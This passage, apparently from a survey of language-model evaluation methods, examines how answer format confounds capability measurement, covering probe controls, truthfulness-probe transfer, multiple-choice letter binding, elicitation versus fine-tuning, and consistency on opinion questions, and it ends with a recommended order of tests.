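*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model "genuinely encodes the target property", but a probe that reads only the format can also have high selectivity if the format predicts the label. The format-only probe classifies 100% of benchmark questions and casual chats correctly. If every prompt gets a random label, any probe will score about 50% on new prompts, because the labels are unrelated to both format and purpose. The format-only probe's selectivity, the difference between these two scores, is therefore about 50 points,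 the same as for a probe that detects purpose perfectly.

A control has to preserve a suspected confound to detect it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes such a control for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Copying works more often from early positions in the reasoning, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and label. The real probes still scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

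The same method would work for evaluation awareness if researchers shuffled the purpose labels within each format. In the usual comparison, every benchmark-style prompt is an evaluation and every casual prompt is deployment, so the shuffle changes no labels. Selectivity is therefore zero, as it should be when purpose and format always vary together. With all four combinations of format and purpose, the shuffle would remove the labels' link to purpose but preserve any link to format. A probe would then score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones only if it detected something besides format, although that could still be the collection a prompt came from.

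In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing a probe's score with a *floor*, the best score that can be achieved from simple inputs alone. When the task is to distinguish benchmark questions from casual chats, a classifier that sees only the format already scores 100%, so no probe score on this task could be evidence that the probe detects more than format.

### Truthfulness probes in new formats

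Researchers also train probes to tell true statements from false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that if a model represents truth consistently, a truth probe should depend on a sentence's meaning, not its form. A probe trained on plain statements should then also work on questions and conversations.

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on statements transferred well to short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly to longer ones with the lie further from the end.

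A probe can transfer poorly when an instruction is added to the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for the same statements with and without an instruction to judge whether the statements are correct. For simple factual tasks, the two probe directions were almost perpendicular, and the probe from prompts without the instruction lost much of its accuracy at certain layers when the instruction was added. Arithmetic probes transferred better. Adding an instruction could therefore change which layer a researcher identifies as representing truth.

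By contrast, *Did you lie?* (2026) reports similar results for three wordings of a follow-up question. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for asking whether the model had lied, 0.79 for whether it had been honest and 0.79 for whether it had been truthful. But the researchers trained a new probe for each wording, so these figures show that the method works across wordings. They don't show that a probe trained on one wording works on another.

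Other studies vary the task or the kind of lie, which changes more than the format. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) describes most pairs of probes as nearly perpendicular because their cosine similarity was below 0.5. That threshold is loose, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0.

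*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements. This is well below chance, so reversing the probe's answers would give about 0.72. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them.

A probe can fail this way even if the model represents truth identically in every format. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let c be some other cue. If c always equals t in the training data, the probe might learn the score t + 2c, which equals 3t and is always correct. If a new format reverses the cue, so that c = −t, the score becomes −t and the probe is always wrong. Training on both formats would make it rely on t. Success after this training doesn't prove that the model has one general truth signal,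 because the probe could combine several cues that each work in only some of the data.

A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information in the new format or stores it elsewhere. Researchers can check by training a new probe on the new format at the same layer. If the new probe succeeds on new topics, where memorized wording can't help, the information is probably still at that layer but in a different direction. If it fails, the information may be missing from that layer or present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

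## Comparing the methods that separate format from capability

Researchers have several ways to investigate why a model fails in one format and passes in another. Each method can rule out the factors it holds fixed, because a factor that stays the same in two conditions can't explain the difference between them.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
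| Crossed design | each format, across both values of the property under study | that format alone produces the result | other differences between the sets of prompts, such as their source |
| Format-only control task | the answer format, with trivial content | that the model can't use the format at all | whether the format gets harder with harder content |
| Option permutation | the question and the option texts | that a preference for a letter or place explains every choice | other shortcuts, such as picking the option that sounds right |
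| Content-only scoring | the model's output | that template errors explain all the lost points | whether writing the template changed the answer |
| Direct probabilities | most of the wording of the two strings | trouble with understanding a question or reporting a judgment | effects of word frequency; whether the model can use its preference when asked |
| Probe | the model and its activations | that the information is missing at that layer | whether the model uses it |
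| Cross-format transfer | the prompt that receives the activations | that the copied activations have no influence in the other format | what they carry, and why a transfer failed |
| Reference circuit, traced where the model succeeds | the set of components | that the new format uses none of them | whether their weak contribution causes the failures |

A control task is informative only when the model fails it, because failure shows that the model has trouble with the format itself, whereas a probe is informative only when it succeeds.

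Crossed designs, such as Devbunova's for purpose and format, can also show that two effects depend on each other. If letters lower a model's score by 24 points on questions in technical language and by 4 points on the same questions in everyday language, neither figure is the general effect of letters.

Comparing a probe with the model's own answers requires equal conditions. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests both on classifying which external capabilities each of the same 920 user requests needs. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes got all three parts of the classification right for 94% of the requests before the model had written anything. But the probes learn from a training set, while the model gets definitions and four labeled examples. A gap between their accuracies could come from this difference in instruction.

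### Why no format is neutral

It may be wrong to treat one format as the reference and the others as distortions. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions in 22 models. In one, the prompt includes the options and the model picks a letter. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the option texts, adjusted for length.

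| Benchmark | Letters | Option texts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

The HellaSwag row alone would suggest that letters hide what models can do, while the ARC row alone would suggest the opposite. Text scoring dates from the evaluation of GPT-3. *OLMES* (2024) explains that picking a letter is not natural for a model that has only learned to predict the next token. But with text scoring the model can't see the options, and a question such as "Which option best describes a renewable energy source?" makes little sense without them.

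Asking for an option's letter may also test a different skill. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that a model can succeed at multiple choice by finding the least incorrect option, without recognizing any option as correct.

### Splitting an accuracy gap

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in free text and 56 with lettered options. It scores 70% on a copying task with letters, in which the prompt states the answer. If knowing the answer and binding it to its letter are independent, and failed binding always gives a wrong letter, then

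P(correct letter) = P(knows) × P(binds) = 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56.

Binding can then account for the whole gap. But if the copying score is 98%, the product is about 0.78, so binding would explain only about 2 of the 24 lost points, and the rest would need another cause.

The exact match in the first case is weaker evidence than it looks, because it assumes that knowledge and binding are independent. Without that assumption, the same two rates are consistent with any letter score from 50 to 70, depending on whether binding fails mostly on questions the model knows or on those it doesn't.

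Lucky guesses also change the result. If a model that fails to bind picks one of four letters at random, it is still right a quarter of the time. A copying score of 70% then means a binding rate of only 60%, because 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70. The model can also guess among the options when it doesn't know the answer. With k for the rate of knowing and b for the rate of binding,

score = b × [k + (1 − k)/4] + (1 − b)/4,

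which gives 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.61. The model's 56 is now 5 points below what binding predicts. With 100 questions the standard error is also about 5 points, so this could be chance. For a copying score of 98%, the same formula predicts a letter score of 83%, which is higher than in free text because the listed options allow guessing. The unexplained gap grows from 22 points to 27.

The opposite error occurs when binding gets harder as the content gets harder. The model might bind 98% of stated colors to their letters but only 70% of its answers to difficult questions. If we ignore guesses, its letter score would again be 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. Binding would account for the whole drop from 0.80 to 0.56, even though the copying task seemed to rule it out.

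A researcher can learn more by comparing the formats question by question. If the model binds its answer to the right letter 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, it should get about 56 of the 80 questions it knows and 5 of the other 20. Suppose it instead gets 41 of the 80 and 15 of the 20. The total is still the observed 56, but guessing can't plausibly explain 15 out of 20. Seeing the options must help the model with questions it fails in free text, so the letters must lower its score by more than the 24-point gap.

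### Supplying a step instead of multiplying

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, directly measures how performance on a task depends on its prerequisite steps. It compares performance when the model must handle those steps itself, when the prompt supplies their correct results, and when the prompt supplies wrong ones.

In the letter example, the researcher would state the correct answer in each of the 100 difficult prompts before listing the options. A score near 70% would suggest that the model fails at binding, this time with the real content. A score near 98% would show that the model can bind these answers when the prompt gives them, though it might still fail when it only slightly prefers them. Stating wrong answers instead would show how far the model follows the prompt over its own knowledge.

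Even a successful repair doesn't identify the only cause. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, a theoretical paper, calls a system sensitive to an intervention at some stage if the intervention changes the error rate:

Δ = error before − error after.

Changing an early stage also changes everything that depends on it, and stages interact. In the example, dropping the letters lowers the error rate from 44% to 20%. If stating the answers also lowered it to 20%, the two reductions would total 48 points, more than the original 44. Both changes would therefore fix at least some of the same errors, so assigning each stage a fixed share of the errors would make no sense.

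### Drawing out an ability with examples or light training

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The simplest method is to put solved examples in the prompt, which show the model what kind of answer to give, but this often isn't enough. Lee and colleagues gave models up to ten examples in the less suitable format, and the models often still did worse than they had in the better format with no examples.

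Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small dataset. In 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reported that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred 16-bit parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, which leaves little room for new facts but may be plenty for learning the expected form of the answer.

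Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs in training. Their *excess description length* (EDL) adds up how much worse the model predicts each new training answer than the finished model predicts unseen ones:

EDL = Σ (loss on answer i before training on it − final test loss).

Suppose one model's loss is 2 bits on each of the first two answers and 0.2 bits on every later answer, and its final test loss is also 0.2 bits. Its EDL is 2 × (2 − 0.2) = 3.6 bits. Another model's loss falls steadily from 2 to 0.2 bits over 1,000 answers, so its EDL is about 900 bits. Both models start and finish with the same loss, but the first seems to have needed only a hint, while the second seems to have learned the task.

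Format can hide this difference. If every answer must begin with "The answer is", and that phrase adds 10 bits for each model on each of the first two examples, the first model's EDL rises from 3.6 to 23.6 bits, most of which is unrelated to the ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself.

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 study, applied EDL to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It found that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to elicit it. Because EDL depends on the training procedure, comparisons between models must use the same procedure.

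### Telling elicitation from teaching

Light training can raise a model's score without revealing existing knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have learned about earlier because it predated the dataset. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious patterns in the questions.

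This matters for tests of *unlearning*, in which developers train a model to lose selected information and evaluators then try to recover it. An evaluator who saw a similar gain might conclude that the model had never lost the information. That conclusion can also depend on the answer format, because in some of the tests fine-tuning restored accuracy when the researchers scored letters but not when they scored the option texts. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit how much information they add and report results in several formats. Repeating the training on facts the model can't know would show how much of a gain comes from the questions themselves.

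*How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write how-to instructions, uses two checks to test whether its gains come only from learning the format. The first applies the same training to earlier and later versions of Olmo 3 7B. Format is quick to learn, so a gain from format alone should appear even in early versions, but the gains required a more mature model. The second restricts training to certain topics, because a gain from format should carry over to all other topics. The paper concludes that format can't explain its gains. This doesn't establish that training elicited an existing capability, because a mature model may also be better at learning new things.

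A sudden improvement isn't evidence of a new ability either. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, analyze training that rewards good answers but penalizes departures from the original model. For two answers a and b,

log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p(a)/p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β,

where p and q are the probabilities before and after training, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right answer is originally a thousandth as likely as a wrong one, and its reward is 1 point higher. With β = 0.2, training makes it about a seventh as likely as the wrong answer. With β = 0.1, it becomes 22 times as likely. The model could already produce this answer, but it would have looked incapable before training and capable afterwards.

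Li and Liu call such a change elicitation, and reserve "creation" for training that extends what the model can practically produce. The boundary depends on how many attempts the model gets. An answer with a probability of 1% appears at least once in 10% of tests with ten attempts, and in 63% of tests with a hundred.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, also find a continuum. They look for the shortest program that can use a model's weights to reach a given score, counting any training data or new parameters as part of it. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes performed strongly on some tasks, but models that had only been pretrained often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled size at which adaptation stops being superficial, so they report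 the trade-off between size and score instead of choosing a cutoff.

### Three meanings of "underlying capability"

The disagreement about elicitation is partly about what a capability is. One view defines a capability as the best performance anyone can obtain from the model. This definition suits safety testing, because a dangerous ability is still dangerous even if only an expert prompt brings it out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training.

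A model's best performance is hard to establish, because a better prompt may always exist and enough training can add almost any ability. Li and Liu also point out that a language model assigns some probability to nearly every string, so "can produce" needs a practical limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success exceeds a threshold, which excludes lucky guesses.

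Choosing the best format after the fact also raises scores through luck. A model that guesses independently in two formats with four options gets at least one of them right on 44% of the questions. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to choose the format for each question and say the resulting gains better reveal what models can do. But the classifier's input includes the index of the answer. If that means the correct answer, the classifier could learn to choose the letter format whenever the correct answer is at a letter that models favor.

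Capability can also be defined as performance under the fewest task demands, which is close to Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence by ideal conditions. This definition allows fairer comparisons between small and large models, or between models and people. Millière and Rathkopf add the criterion that a demand matters for a system if the failure comes from internal parts that play no role in its normal successes. By this criterion, a broken letter lookup would be a separate problem from a lack of medical knowledge.

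The problem with this view is that there is no agreed way to count demands. Scoring the option texts seems less demanding than asking for a letter, since the model doesn't have to produce an answer, yet it lowers the average MMLU score by 23 points. Removing a demand may also remove part of the ability being tested, since a model's preference between two strings shows little about whether it could write a correct sentence.

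The third view treats capability as performance relative to a stated elicitation. Li and Liu make it relative to the model, the way of choosing its output, the scoring and the computing budget. Other researchers can then check the claim and argue about particular tests rather than hidden abilities. The objection is that this gives a model as many capabilities as there are protocols. Scores of 80% in free text and 56% with letters would then reflect two capabilities, so the letter format could not have hidden a single underlying one.

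Averaging over formats gives a single score. *The Master Key Hypothesis* averages performance over a range of questions and prompts, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for stable patterns across groups of similar test items, so that a diagnosis doesn't rest on one failure. But the result depends on which prompts the researcher includes. In the example, an equal mix of free text and letters gives 68%, which isn't the model's score in either format.

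The relative definition is the safest for reporting a format effect, because using it requires no claims beyond the measurements. To say that the model "really" knows 80 answers, one must also argue that the requirement to answer with a letter is irrelevant. That argument is easy to defend if the model's users will read free text, but hard if another program will read only the letter.

### Questions without a correct answer

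On opinion questions, a researcher can't check which format gives more correct answers. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measure consistency instead, as the share of prompt variants on which a model gives its most common answer:

consistency = (count of the most common answer) / (number of variants).

Across four model families, consistency averaged 0.849 on questions with a correct answer and 0.787 on questions about politics and values. Rewording the questions made little difference to either. Changing the layout reduced consistency to 0.873 for factual questions and 0.743 for opinion questions, and reordering the options reduced it to 0.485 and 0.328.

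The figures for option order look too low. A model can't give the correct answer more often than its most common answer, so accuracy can't exceed consistency. A consistency of 0.485 would mean the models got fewer than half of the reordered factual questions right, but Lee and colleagues measured average letter scores of 64 to 89% on MMLU and ARC, two of the same three benchmarks, in models from three of the same families. The figures may be low because some scores track the letter instead of the option's content. Kamal and colleagues describe converting replaced labels back to the originals, but are less clear about how they handled moved options.

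Studies also disagree about the direction of the effect. The review in *GYROval* (2026) reports that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found models' survey choices nearly random after correcting for order and label preferences. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural patterns when models could answer freely, while Moore and colleagues found fairly similar answers in both formats. Shen and colleagues found string probabilities the most robust of several scoring methods, but a model that always agrees is perfectly consistent, so robustness alone doesn't make a score a better measure of opinion.

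Human survey answers can serve as an outside reference if used with care. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a model predicted people's answers about retirement on a scale from 0 to 100. Its answers were more spread out when it could give any number, and clustered at a few values when it had to choose a multiple of 10. The model underestimated the human average in both formats, so comparing the formats only with each other would not have revealed the error.

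How closely models resemble people can depend on the answer format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were closer to people on rating scales than on questions that allow only one choice. The paper attributes this partly to how the results are calculated, because ratings are averaged for each option and the options no longer exclude one another. For open answers, its "refused" category also includes replies that match none of the options.

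If no format is correct, researchers have to choose one based on the purpose of the test. Free text is the natural choice for testing what a chatbot will tell its users, and the original survey format is the natural choice for comparing a model with survey respondents. Claiming that the model holds an opinion requires more evidence. At the least, the model should express the same view in several formats and when the question is worded the opposite way.

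### An order for the tests

The tests that take the least effort should come first, because they can make the more laborious ones unnecessary. Their results are also evidence in their own right. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that prompting is a behavioral science that complements work on a model's internals.

1. Read a sample of the raw answers, then score them both strictly and for content only. For letter probabilities, check that the model would actually write the most probable letter.
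2. Give the same questions in at least two formats and compare the results question by question. Repeat each prompt to see how much the answers vary by chance.
3. Move the option texts and change the labels, in separate runs.
4. Run the copying task, then state the answers in the difficult prompts themselves.
5. Cross the format with anything else that changed, such as the wording, the length or the place of the instruction.
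6. Add solved examples, then try light fine-tuning. Test on new topics, and repeat the training on facts the model can't know.
7. If a gap remains and the model's weights are available, train a separate probe for each format and test it on both.
8. Patch activations between formats, on failed questions as well as successful ones. First check that the same patch works between two prompts in one format.
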